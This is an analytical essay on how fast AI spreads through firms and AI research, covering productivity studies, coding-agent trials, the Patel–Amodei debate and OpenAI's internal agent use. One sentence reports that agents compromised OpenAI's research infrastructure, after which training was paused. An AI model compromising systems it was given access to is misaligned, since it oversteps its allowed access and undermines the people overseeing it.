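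| Stage | What limits its speed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | AI researchers may be unusually bad at finding new paradigms |
| Products | Making a capable model reliable enough to use | A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't answer exam questions all day |
| Early adoption | Users have to learn, and risky uses need caution | Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, under 1 per cent of users used them on a given day |
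| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits have to change | Air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-20th century |

Slow adoption can also hold back the earlier stages. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn from practical use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on the road to make the cars good enough for more roads.

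Narayanan and Kapoor think most evidence of rapid adoption measures access rather than use. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook or Instagram. But a social network is of little use until a user's friends join, whereas a chatbot is useful from the first day. Two months is also too short for anyone to reorganise their work. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users, though by early 2026 it had at least 800 million weekly users. If these figures are comparable, growth slowed after the first two months to roughly a doubling each year.

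The example of thinking models partly counts against their argument. Few people used these models when they had to choose them from a menu, but use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to thinking automatically. Most users had not learned anything new. The obstacle was in the product, so OpenAI could remove it for everyone at once.

Sarma and colleagues describe the view, held by critics who expect faster change, that a highly capable AI could adapt itself to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so improving its design can't remove them. They give the same reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks much depends on whether AI can repeatedly improve itself, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if it can.

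Their reply works better for legal limits than for organisational ones. A more capable model still cannot grant itself a medical licence, but rewriting a firm's procedures and training its staff are mostly intellectual work, which a sufficiently capable model could do. Such a model might considerably shorten the organisational delays while the legal ones remained.

Some readers accept the economic argument but not the essay's relaxed view of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to one of them in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their forecast of slow effects on the labour market depends on slow diffusion, while their argument about misuse depends on society becoming more resilient, which they say requires heavy investment.

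Some of the apparent lag may also come from overestimating the models. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, notes that the tasks easiest to test are often the least like professional work. A firm that doesn't adopt a model with excellent test scores may have found that the model can't do the job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have argued over how much of the delay this explains.

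### Rebuilding the factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which Paul David studied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). As Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email*, most factories in 1900 had a large central steam engine that drove the machines through overhead shafts and belts. With hindsight, the best way to use electricity was to put a small motor on each machine, but most factories took decades to do so.

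Replacing a factory's steam engine with one big electric motor changed little, because the shafts and belts stayed in place. Factories gained much more when they removed the shafts. Buildings could be lighter and cheaper without shafts to support, and no longer needed several storeys to keep the shafts short. Managers could arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the plant, and could stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest.

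Engineers understood these advantages by about 1900. But an owner with a working steam-powered plant had little reason to scrap it, so the new designs appeared first in growing industries that had to build new factories, such as tobacco and transport equipment. In the 1920s, productivity growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year higher than before. David found that it accelerated more in industries that had installed more of the new motors. The motors may not have caused all of the improvement, since factories in growing industries were also newer in other ways.

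David's study supports the claim that the largest gains come from reorganising work, but it can't be used to predict how long that will take with AI. A firm can change how it handles invoices without putting up a new building, but it may still have to renegotiate contracts, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, and none of these gets faster just because the technology is software.

### Why measured productivity can dip first

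Reorganisation also costs money, and official statistics miss much of this spending. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that the statistics therefore understate the benefits of a major new technology at first and overstate them later.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of output a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The ten workers have developed a better way of running the firm, but the statistics don't count it as output. When all 100 return to production, they make 115 units a year. Measured productivity is now 28 per cent above its low point. That exaggerates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on an investment that the statistics never recorded. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips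 and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

The effect can be large. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software, they put American *total factor productivity*, which compares output with labour and capital together, 15.9 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2017. In 2018 they found that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

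McElheran et al. (2025) found early losses at firms that adopted industrial AI between 2017 and 2021. The losses varied with a firm's age, strategy and management practices. Large firms can spread the costs of AI over more output, but they also have more to reorganise.

The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. The many firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey that reported no effect might be near the bottom of a J-curve, or they might have bought tools that don't help much. To tell which, we also need to know how much the firms are spending on reorganisation and whether their output eventually rises.

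### From writing code to shipping software

In software, researchers can see where gains are lost because they can count output at several stages. Programmers save their changes in small bundles called *commits*. They then open a *pull request*, which proposes adding the changes to the shared program, and a colleague usually reviews it before the changes are added. A *release* is a finished version packaged for users.

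In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in accepted pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so output by this measure had doubled ten months after the order.

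To estimate how much of the doubling in output was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started using it. They subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more. Two other methods, which compared users only with people who had not yet started, put the average gain at 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from zero. AI may therefore have caused much less than the full doubling.

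The company was also close to an ideal setting, with no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code projects started since 2022. The increase in older projects was about 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

Reviewing then became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to about 84 per cent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is some evidence that quality held up, but that measure misses undiscovered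 faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the gains further by combining the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who were using AI privately.

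They studied autocomplete that suggests code as a programmer types, agents that work under a programmer's supervision, and agents that work alone. The table gives the increases from the first two, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
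| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The study's headline result is that the three tools together increased commits by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the releases figure excludes agents that work alone, whose effect the researchers could not isolate. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent, still far more than releases.

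Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the two parameters in this formula to fit the results for autocomplete. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the actual 1.51. As A grows without limit, output at the next stage approaches only 1.59 times its original level, because people there would still have the same time to organise and check the code.

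Supervised agents passed that limit, raising the number of files changed by 187 per cent. According to Demirer and colleagues, this is because the agents also help at later stages, so the bottleneck moves closer to release as tools improve. Automated review at the company He and colleagues studied is consistent with this, since it helped with the stage that had started to hold up work.

The two studies differ on why gains grow over time. The study by He and colleagues found that developers gained more as they used AI more, but could not separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues think better models were the main cause. Among early users of Claude Code, gains fell, levelled off for months, and rose sharply only after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Users of an autocomplete tool whose model did not change saw no similar rise. If better models were the main cause,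 much of what looks like users learning slowly was users waiting for better tools. Programming experience may still matter. A study described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* found that less experienced programmers used AI most, but only experienced ones became more productive.

Releasing software doesn't mean anyone will use it. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new products in online stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps and Chrome extensions also increased, but by less. Yet total use of each month's new products in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores, judging by downloads or, for iPhone apps, by ratings. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per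 cent.

These figures leave out software that firms build for their own use, where the gains may be larger. They also don't show why the new apps found so few users. Many of the apps may be badly made, in which case better AI could help. Or people may have no time to try more apps, however good the apps are.

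## Whether slow adoption shows a limit of the models or of their users

If firms are slow to adopt AI because the models can't do the work, adoption will rise when the models improve. If the firms are the obstacle, adoption could keep rising for years even if nobody trained another model. Dwarkesh Patel and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued about this in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

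### The exchange between Patel and Amodei

Patel called diffusion "cope", meaning a comforting excuse that people make when a model can't do something. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms readily hire people, although hiring is slow and expensive. They pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages.
2. An AI should be easier to bring in than a person. It can read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes, its copies can share what they know, and a firm that has vetted one copy has vetted them all.
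3. Firms still hire people for work that AI seems able to do.
4. Therefore the AI must lack something that people have.

Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Choosing the best clips from a transcript requires only reading and writing, which should suit a language model, and he rates the models' attempts at seven out of ten. But he can't coach a model to improve as he would an employee, so he still pays people to choose the clips.

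Amodei replied that the capability of the models is growing on a fast exponential, and that their spread through the economy is a second fast exponential that follows from the first. Based on Anthropic's revenue growth, he expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. He gave the example of Claude Code, which a developer can install easily, but which individuals and start-ups adopt many months before large companies do. In a large company, lawyers and security staff must approve it, leaders must decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million, and somebody must plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

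Patel and Amodei disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests. Patel accepted that diffusion might slow things slightly, and said he was objecting to people who claim that AGI is basically here and only diffusion is holding it back. Amodei said he didn't believe that either. He also named a technical obstacle: models must become more reliable at operating a computer through its screen. Their scores on a standard test of this had risen from about 15 per cent to 65–70 per cent in 15 months. Both men therefore think models and users each cause some of the delay, but they disagree about how much.

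### Is an AI easier to bring in than a person?

The $50 trillion overstates the puzzle, because much of it pays for physical work that no language model could do. Hiring is also expensive, but firms already have contracts, references and trial periods for it, and one manager can often hire one person. A firm that buys Claude Code decides for thousands of staff at once and gives new software access to its code. But firms go through most of the steps of adopting a product only once, so these steps can explain why a firm starts late but not why it gains little after it has started.

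An AI's advantages as a recruit have drawbacks. If every copy is the same, they all have the same weaknesses, whereas a hundred employees make different mistakes. Reading all of a firm's documents helps only if the firm has written down what matters. Second Thoughts quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's point that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, including how people there actually do things.

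Firms that have adopted AI still hire people. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and found no significant change in employment after firms adopted AI coding tools. For agents, they could rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9 per cent. Their estimate for engineers is less precise and doesn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8 per cent. Slow purchasing can't explain these results, because the firms already had the tools. But the results don't show that the models were weak either, since a firm that can produce software more cheaply may want more of it.

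Patel must therefore also assume that the costs of adopting AI are small compared with its benefits. Even then, the argument shows only that the models lack something, which might not be the ability to learn on the job.

### Skill, reliability, context and learning

Benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can do a well-defined task when it has all the information it needs. A job also requires reliability, which means succeeding nearly every time, including in conditions nobody tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference the *capability-reliability gap* and consider it a major barrier to useful AI agents. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent and it can't correct them, it will finish the job without error only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed 90 per cent of the time. A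 small improvement on a benchmark can therefore make an unusable agent useful.

An AI system can also be much less reliable in use than in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

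*Context* is knowledge of a particular firm, its customers and its past decisions. Amodei argued that a coding agent can get this by reading the existing code, which might take a new employee six months to understand. Patel answered that programming is unusual because so much of the relevant knowledge is already in the code. An editor's sense of what an audience likes is seldom written down.

Learning over months is different again, because it means improving through correction. Amodei said a model can hold about a million tokens in its working memory, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that it learns from examples there. He thought this might be enough for AI to earn trillions of dollars, and that there was a good chance of solving longer-term learning within a year or two. Patel objected that working memories had hardly grown for two years and that users found models got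 worse as they filled up. Amodei considered both engineering problems.

Whether missing context counts as a limit of the model or of its user depends partly on definitions. If Patel wrote down everything his editors had learned, the same model might do better work for him. Davidson would count that work as a task AI can "readily" perform only if such preparation is worthwhile and would take less than a year.

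Tests by willing users can rule out some explanations for poor results. Epoch AI's staff were willing to try the six models that fell short in Hong's test of real work, so slow purchasing cannot explain that result, though better instructions might have helped.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

Patel supported his case with an experiment that measured how long developers took to complete tasks, though he described it as finding that they got about 20 per cent less work merged when they used AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed. For those tasks, the developers mostly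 used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, between February and June 2025.

The developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed the saving had been 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

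These results support Patel's view for the models of the time. The developers had AI tools, training in how to use them and no approvals to wait for. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They said the AI made no use of important unwritten knowledge about their projects. Becker and colleagues found no clear sign that the developers got faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, although that may be too little practice to change how somebody works. They warned against applying the result to newer models, small projects or unfamiliar code.

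A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For ten developers from the original trial, AI now seemed to reduce task time by 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase, and both intervals include zero.

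METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took.

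People's own estimates are higher. In a survey by METR (2026) of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, although that month fell within the trial in which developers using AI were slower. METR staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

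Amodei told Patel that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous", because commercial pressure left no time for pretending to be productive. The first trial shows why such impressions need checking. Yet he put the total speed-up at only 15–20 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent six months earlier. Anthropic didn't need to buy Claude Code or be persuaded to try it, so the gain must have been small mainly because of the limits of the models, or because faster coding doesn't help with some parts of research.

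*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the more recent acceleration at Anthropic roughly doubled the pace, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of that acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace falls to 1.4 times the old one if the analysis includes models from other laboratories.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

| Observation | If models are the main obstacle | If users are the main obstacle |
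|---|---|---|
| People keep the same model for a year | Use and gains soon level off | Use and gains keep growing |
| Old and new firms get the same tool | Similar gains for similar work | New firms gain more, having fewer old procedures to change |
| Users suddenly get a better model | Output jumps | Output changes little at first |

The evidence on unchanged models is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early users of Claude Code levelled off until a better model arrived, which suggests that the model was holding them back. But users also let Claude Code work alone for longer as they gained experience, which suggests that their inexperience caused some of the delay. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blames users in Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). He says workers give AI tasks that are too small, as if it were a search engine, or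 far too large, such as solving billion-dollar problems. Only the first mistake is clearly the user's fault, because a model's inability to do a larger task is a limit of the model, even if the worker should have known better than to assign it.

New organisations seem to gain more from AI. Workers at start-ups reported larger gains in METR's survey, and He and colleagues found much larger gains in new code projects than in old ones. These differences may reflect limits of the models as well as of their users, because old projects are also harder for the models. They tend to contain more code and more unwritten knowledge, which the developers in the 2025 trial said AI handled badly. A better test would give old and new firms the same tool for equally difficult work.

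Chen and Stratton found delays of both kinds. The time firms took to get through security checks, legal approval and small trials varied widely, which supports Amodei's view. After firms adopted agents, developers wrote 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for changes to a larger share of submissions. The slower reviews may be the organisation's problem, but the extra corrections suggest that the AI's code also contributed to the delay.

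METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

After the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, most of the affected developers went back to Opus 4.8. The rate at which they got work merged barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase. Starting to use any coding agent made a much larger difference than having a better one.

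The two results are compatible. METR's participants had one measurable target and didn't need a colleague's approval, while the developers in Hua's study had to get their work into a shared program. The withdrawal was also short, and Opus 4.8 is a later model than the one in METR's comparison. If the results hold up, they suggest that the main obstacle in programming changed between 2025 and 2026. In early 2025, the tools weren't good enough to help experienced developers. A year later they were, but further improvements did little to increase finished work because reviewing and other steps had become the limit.

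### Would stronger AI remove its own barriers?

A stronger AI might adapt itself to each organisation. Second Thoughts suggests it might also be so useful that firms adopt it despite the obstacles. Or start-ups and lightly regulated countries might use it to outcompete everyone else, and reluctant firms could lose their customers without ever changing their minds.

The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that if more advanced AI took less time to adopt, impact would rise faster than capability. Suppose AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks arrives in 2030 and takes six years to come into full use, while AI that could do all of them arrives in 2033 and takes four. Capability takes three years to rise from the lower level to the higher one, but impact takes only one, from 2036 to 2037. If the stronger AI took only two years to adopt, it would be in full use by 2035, before the weaker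 one.

Amodei says large companies already skip parts of their usual purchasing process for Claude Code, and adopt it faster than they adopted plain access to Anthropic's models. He has an interest in saying so, and Claude Code is also a more finished product, so the stronger model may not be the reason for the faster adoption.

He still doubts the delay would disappear. A model can rewrite the old program that checks a firm's code, but people have to ask it to and change its security permissions. Even with AI as able as a "country of geniuses in a data center", he thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years to arrive, or at most five. Cures would take time to manufacture, test and distribute. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and polio survives decades after the first vaccine.

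Greater capability can also lengthen the delay, as it did with Mythos Preview. A firm might likewise be more careful about giving access to its bank accounts to a very capable agent than to a weak one.

### The "sonic boom" argument

If stronger AI is coming soon and will be easier to adopt, a firm may see little point in reorganising around the AI it has. Most jobs are designed for one person who knows the full context, so handing a fifth of the tasks to a machine means redesigning the rest. If the redesign takes longer than the wait for an AI that can do the whole job, firms may skip partial automation and then automate a great deal at once. People call this the "sonic boom" argument because a supersonic aircraft outruns its own noise, which then reaches listeners all at once.

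Suppose a firm could spend $2 million on an 18-month reorganisation that would then save $200,000 a month. If an AI that can do the whole job without reorganisation arrives after 24 months, the firm gets only six months of savings, worth $1.2 million, and would have done better to wait. If the AI arrives after 36 months, the firm saves $3.6 million, more than the reorganisation cost. A firm that considers the two dates equally likely expects to save $2.4 million, so it should go ahead. Firms will therefore skip partial automation only if they are fairly confident that something much better is close.

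The example also assumes that the reorganisation becomes worthless when the better AI arrives, but often it would still be useful. A firm that has organised its records, settled its security rules and taught its staff to check an AI's work can usually keep all of this when it changes models. Some partial automation needs hardly any reorganisation, such as when a developer installs a coding tool. A firm that waits may also lose business to a rival that adopts AI sooner.

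Davidson accepts a weaker version of the argument. He thinks a lack of time to reorganise would bring partial and full automation closer together, but partial automation would still come first because it needs less capable AI. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) also counts against the strong version. It describes firms that have begun to change their ways of working but have not yet rebuilt them, and suggests that such firms may prefer partial automation to broad investment in new skills.

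Rising adoption figures don't refute the argument that firms are waiting for better models, because firms can use AI in shallow ways while they put off deeper changes. A better test would be to ask managers whether they have postponed a reorganisation because they expect a better model, and then check whether they reorganise when it comes out.

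## Why AI research may adopt AI before the rest of the economy

A company that builds AI can use it in its own research without finding a customer first. Many of the delays that slow adoption in a hospital or a bank therefore hardly apply to AI research, which could adopt AI years before other sectors do. AI might then speed up its own development while national statistics still show almost no effect.

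### What laboratories have that other firms lack

AI developers get the best models first. Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model fifteen weeks before the public did. While customers learn to use one model, the developer's researchers may already be working with its successor.

AI laboratories also don't need to buy their own models or sign a contract to use them, and nobody needs a licence to do machine learning research, as doctors do to treat patients. Managers can still restrict a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a report of 6 September, describes how the company found in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

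AI research suits AI because much of it consists of writing programs, running them and reading the results, all of which an agent can do through a computer. Researchers can often tell from a test score within hours whether a change helped, whereas a new medical treatment might take years to check. A failed experiment also usually wastes computing time without hurting anyone.

AI researchers also understand the tools. OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of coding agents faster than the company's other teams. The teams have the same employer, so slow purchasing can't explain the difference, though the researchers' work may suit agents better. The agents also help with technical problems. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them.

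Finally, an AI laboratory gains more from saving time than, for example, a law firm does. The laboratory can spend an hour saved with AI on improving the model, which may then save it two hours on the next project.

Davidson expected AI's impact on AI research to follow its capability fairly closely, because regulation would probably interfere less and laboratories would want to use AI there. In Open Philanthropy's summary, his median estimate is that AI would take five years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of research tasks to all of them, two years longer than in the whole economy. The period is longer because it starts earlier. He expected AI to have automated more than 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in AI research by the time it could automate 20 per cent of those in the whole economy.

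### The tasks that remain

Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, and four of them go on writing code. If AI cuts the coding time to nothing, the project takes six days, so the researcher works 10/6 or 1.67 times as fast. If AI removes a share a of the working time:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)

Removing 20 per cent of the time gives a speed-up of 1.25, and removing 40 per cent gives 1.67. Removing 90 per cent gives 10, and removing 95 per cent gives 20, so time saved on the last few tasks increases the speed-up far more than time saved on the first few.

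In practice, someone has to describe each task to the AI and check the result. If the four days of coding become one day of instructing and checking, the project takes seven days and the speed-up is only 1.43 times.

Davidson's guesses are a little higher than the formula's results. His conservative guess was that by the time AI could readily automate 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would have automated 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in AI research and sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. His more aggressive guess was 40 per cent and a factor of 1.8. He gave a 15 per cent chance that the effect would be smaller than the first guess and a 30 per cent chance that it would be larger than the second.

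Davidson's model gives higher figures than the simple formula, which assumes that AI does just enough to keep up with the people doing everything else. In his model, AI can do more of the automated work than people did, because a laboratory can run many copies, and the extra work can partly make up for a shortage of work on other tasks. If agents write a hundred versions of a program instead of one, for example, the researcher may need fewer attempts to find one that works. Davidson sets the strength of this effect so that unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks would give the cube of the simple formula's figure.

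| Share of tasks automated | AI just keeps up: 1/(1 − a) | Unlimited AI labour: 1/(1 − a)³ | Davidson's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | |

Both guesses are close to the simple figure, so they allow for only a modest benefit from extra AI labour. At 20 per cent, the difference may just be rounding.

If extra work on one task cannot make up at all for a shortage of another, the simple figure becomes the maximum instead of the minimum. Thomas Kwa considers this case in a post on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. In one reader's example, half of research time goes on things other than code, so even infinitely fast coding can only double the amount of useful code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

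In all these formulas, a is a share of the work that people did before they had AI. The share of current work that AI does is easier to measure, but it can be misleading because people do different work once they have AI. A 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, since AI makes it easy to write code that has very little value.

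Anthropic has published a measure of this kind. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. For 26 per cent, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.35. Time spent on supervision would lower that figure, but Claude's help with the other 74 per cent of the work would raise it.

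### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI studies the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. It estimates how long each task would take a person and, in the September report, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, uses an updated method.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished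 models. On a project that needs both, people will spend most of their time on that code.

The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The median was 62 per cent higher than in September and up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Emberson finds a similar pace of growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase came from a switch to more expensive models and from changes in how the agents work.

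Neither the 46 per cent nor the $2,400 measures how much faster research is going. The 46 per cent is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. It could rise because the models improved or because people learned which tasks to keep for themselves, and OpenAI warns that it cannot separate the two. The rate also doesn't show how much of AI research consists of such tasks, or whether anyone would have done them before. The $2,400 is the bill for researchers' use of AI, and it includes time agents spent on useless ideas.

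OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing power. If that was the most they would give up, they thought 60 people with agents were worth 100 without, which implies that agents make each person 1.67 times as productive. The answer about computing power implies that each chip is worth 1.43 times as much with agents. These figures are closer to a measure of speed-up than the success rates are, but they are opinions about a hypothetical trade.

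The same researchers complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Who chooses the experiments

Most tests of AI as a researcher combine two skills, carrying out an experiment and deciding which one to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the second separately. One AI system, the Researcher, describes experiments in words, and another, the Coder, writes the programs, runs them and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer.

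The test has eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that models can't train on them, but they published an example that isn't used in the test. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text in every language. Each attempt can use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits and without AI advice. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

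They then compared how much chip time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

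The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' final scores, models' scores have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. Recent progress has therefore mostly meant reaching a good result sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no newly invented components, but the experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have called for any. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and ignored any later gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

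A laboratory that let Opus 5.5 choose its experiments wouldn't necessarily progress 2.3 times as fast, because developing a frontier model takes far more than one chip. The tasks also came with the problem already chosen and a reliable score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though this could be chance with so few tasks.

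*TasteVal* also measures what a model can do, which may be more than laboratories let it do. According to OpenAI's September report, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the company's agents wrote. If models are as good at choosing experiments as *TasteVal* suggests, adoption lags behind capability even inside an AI laboratory.

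### What could hold automated research back

Even AI agents that work without breaks have to wait for experiments to finish. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. But it also had much more computing power, so agents don't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

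An episode in August suggests that chips were already scarce and that researchers wanted to run more experiments than they had chips for. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened its rules on where staff could run Astra. In the work OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to models of Astra's class fell by 59 per cent over the next week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power.

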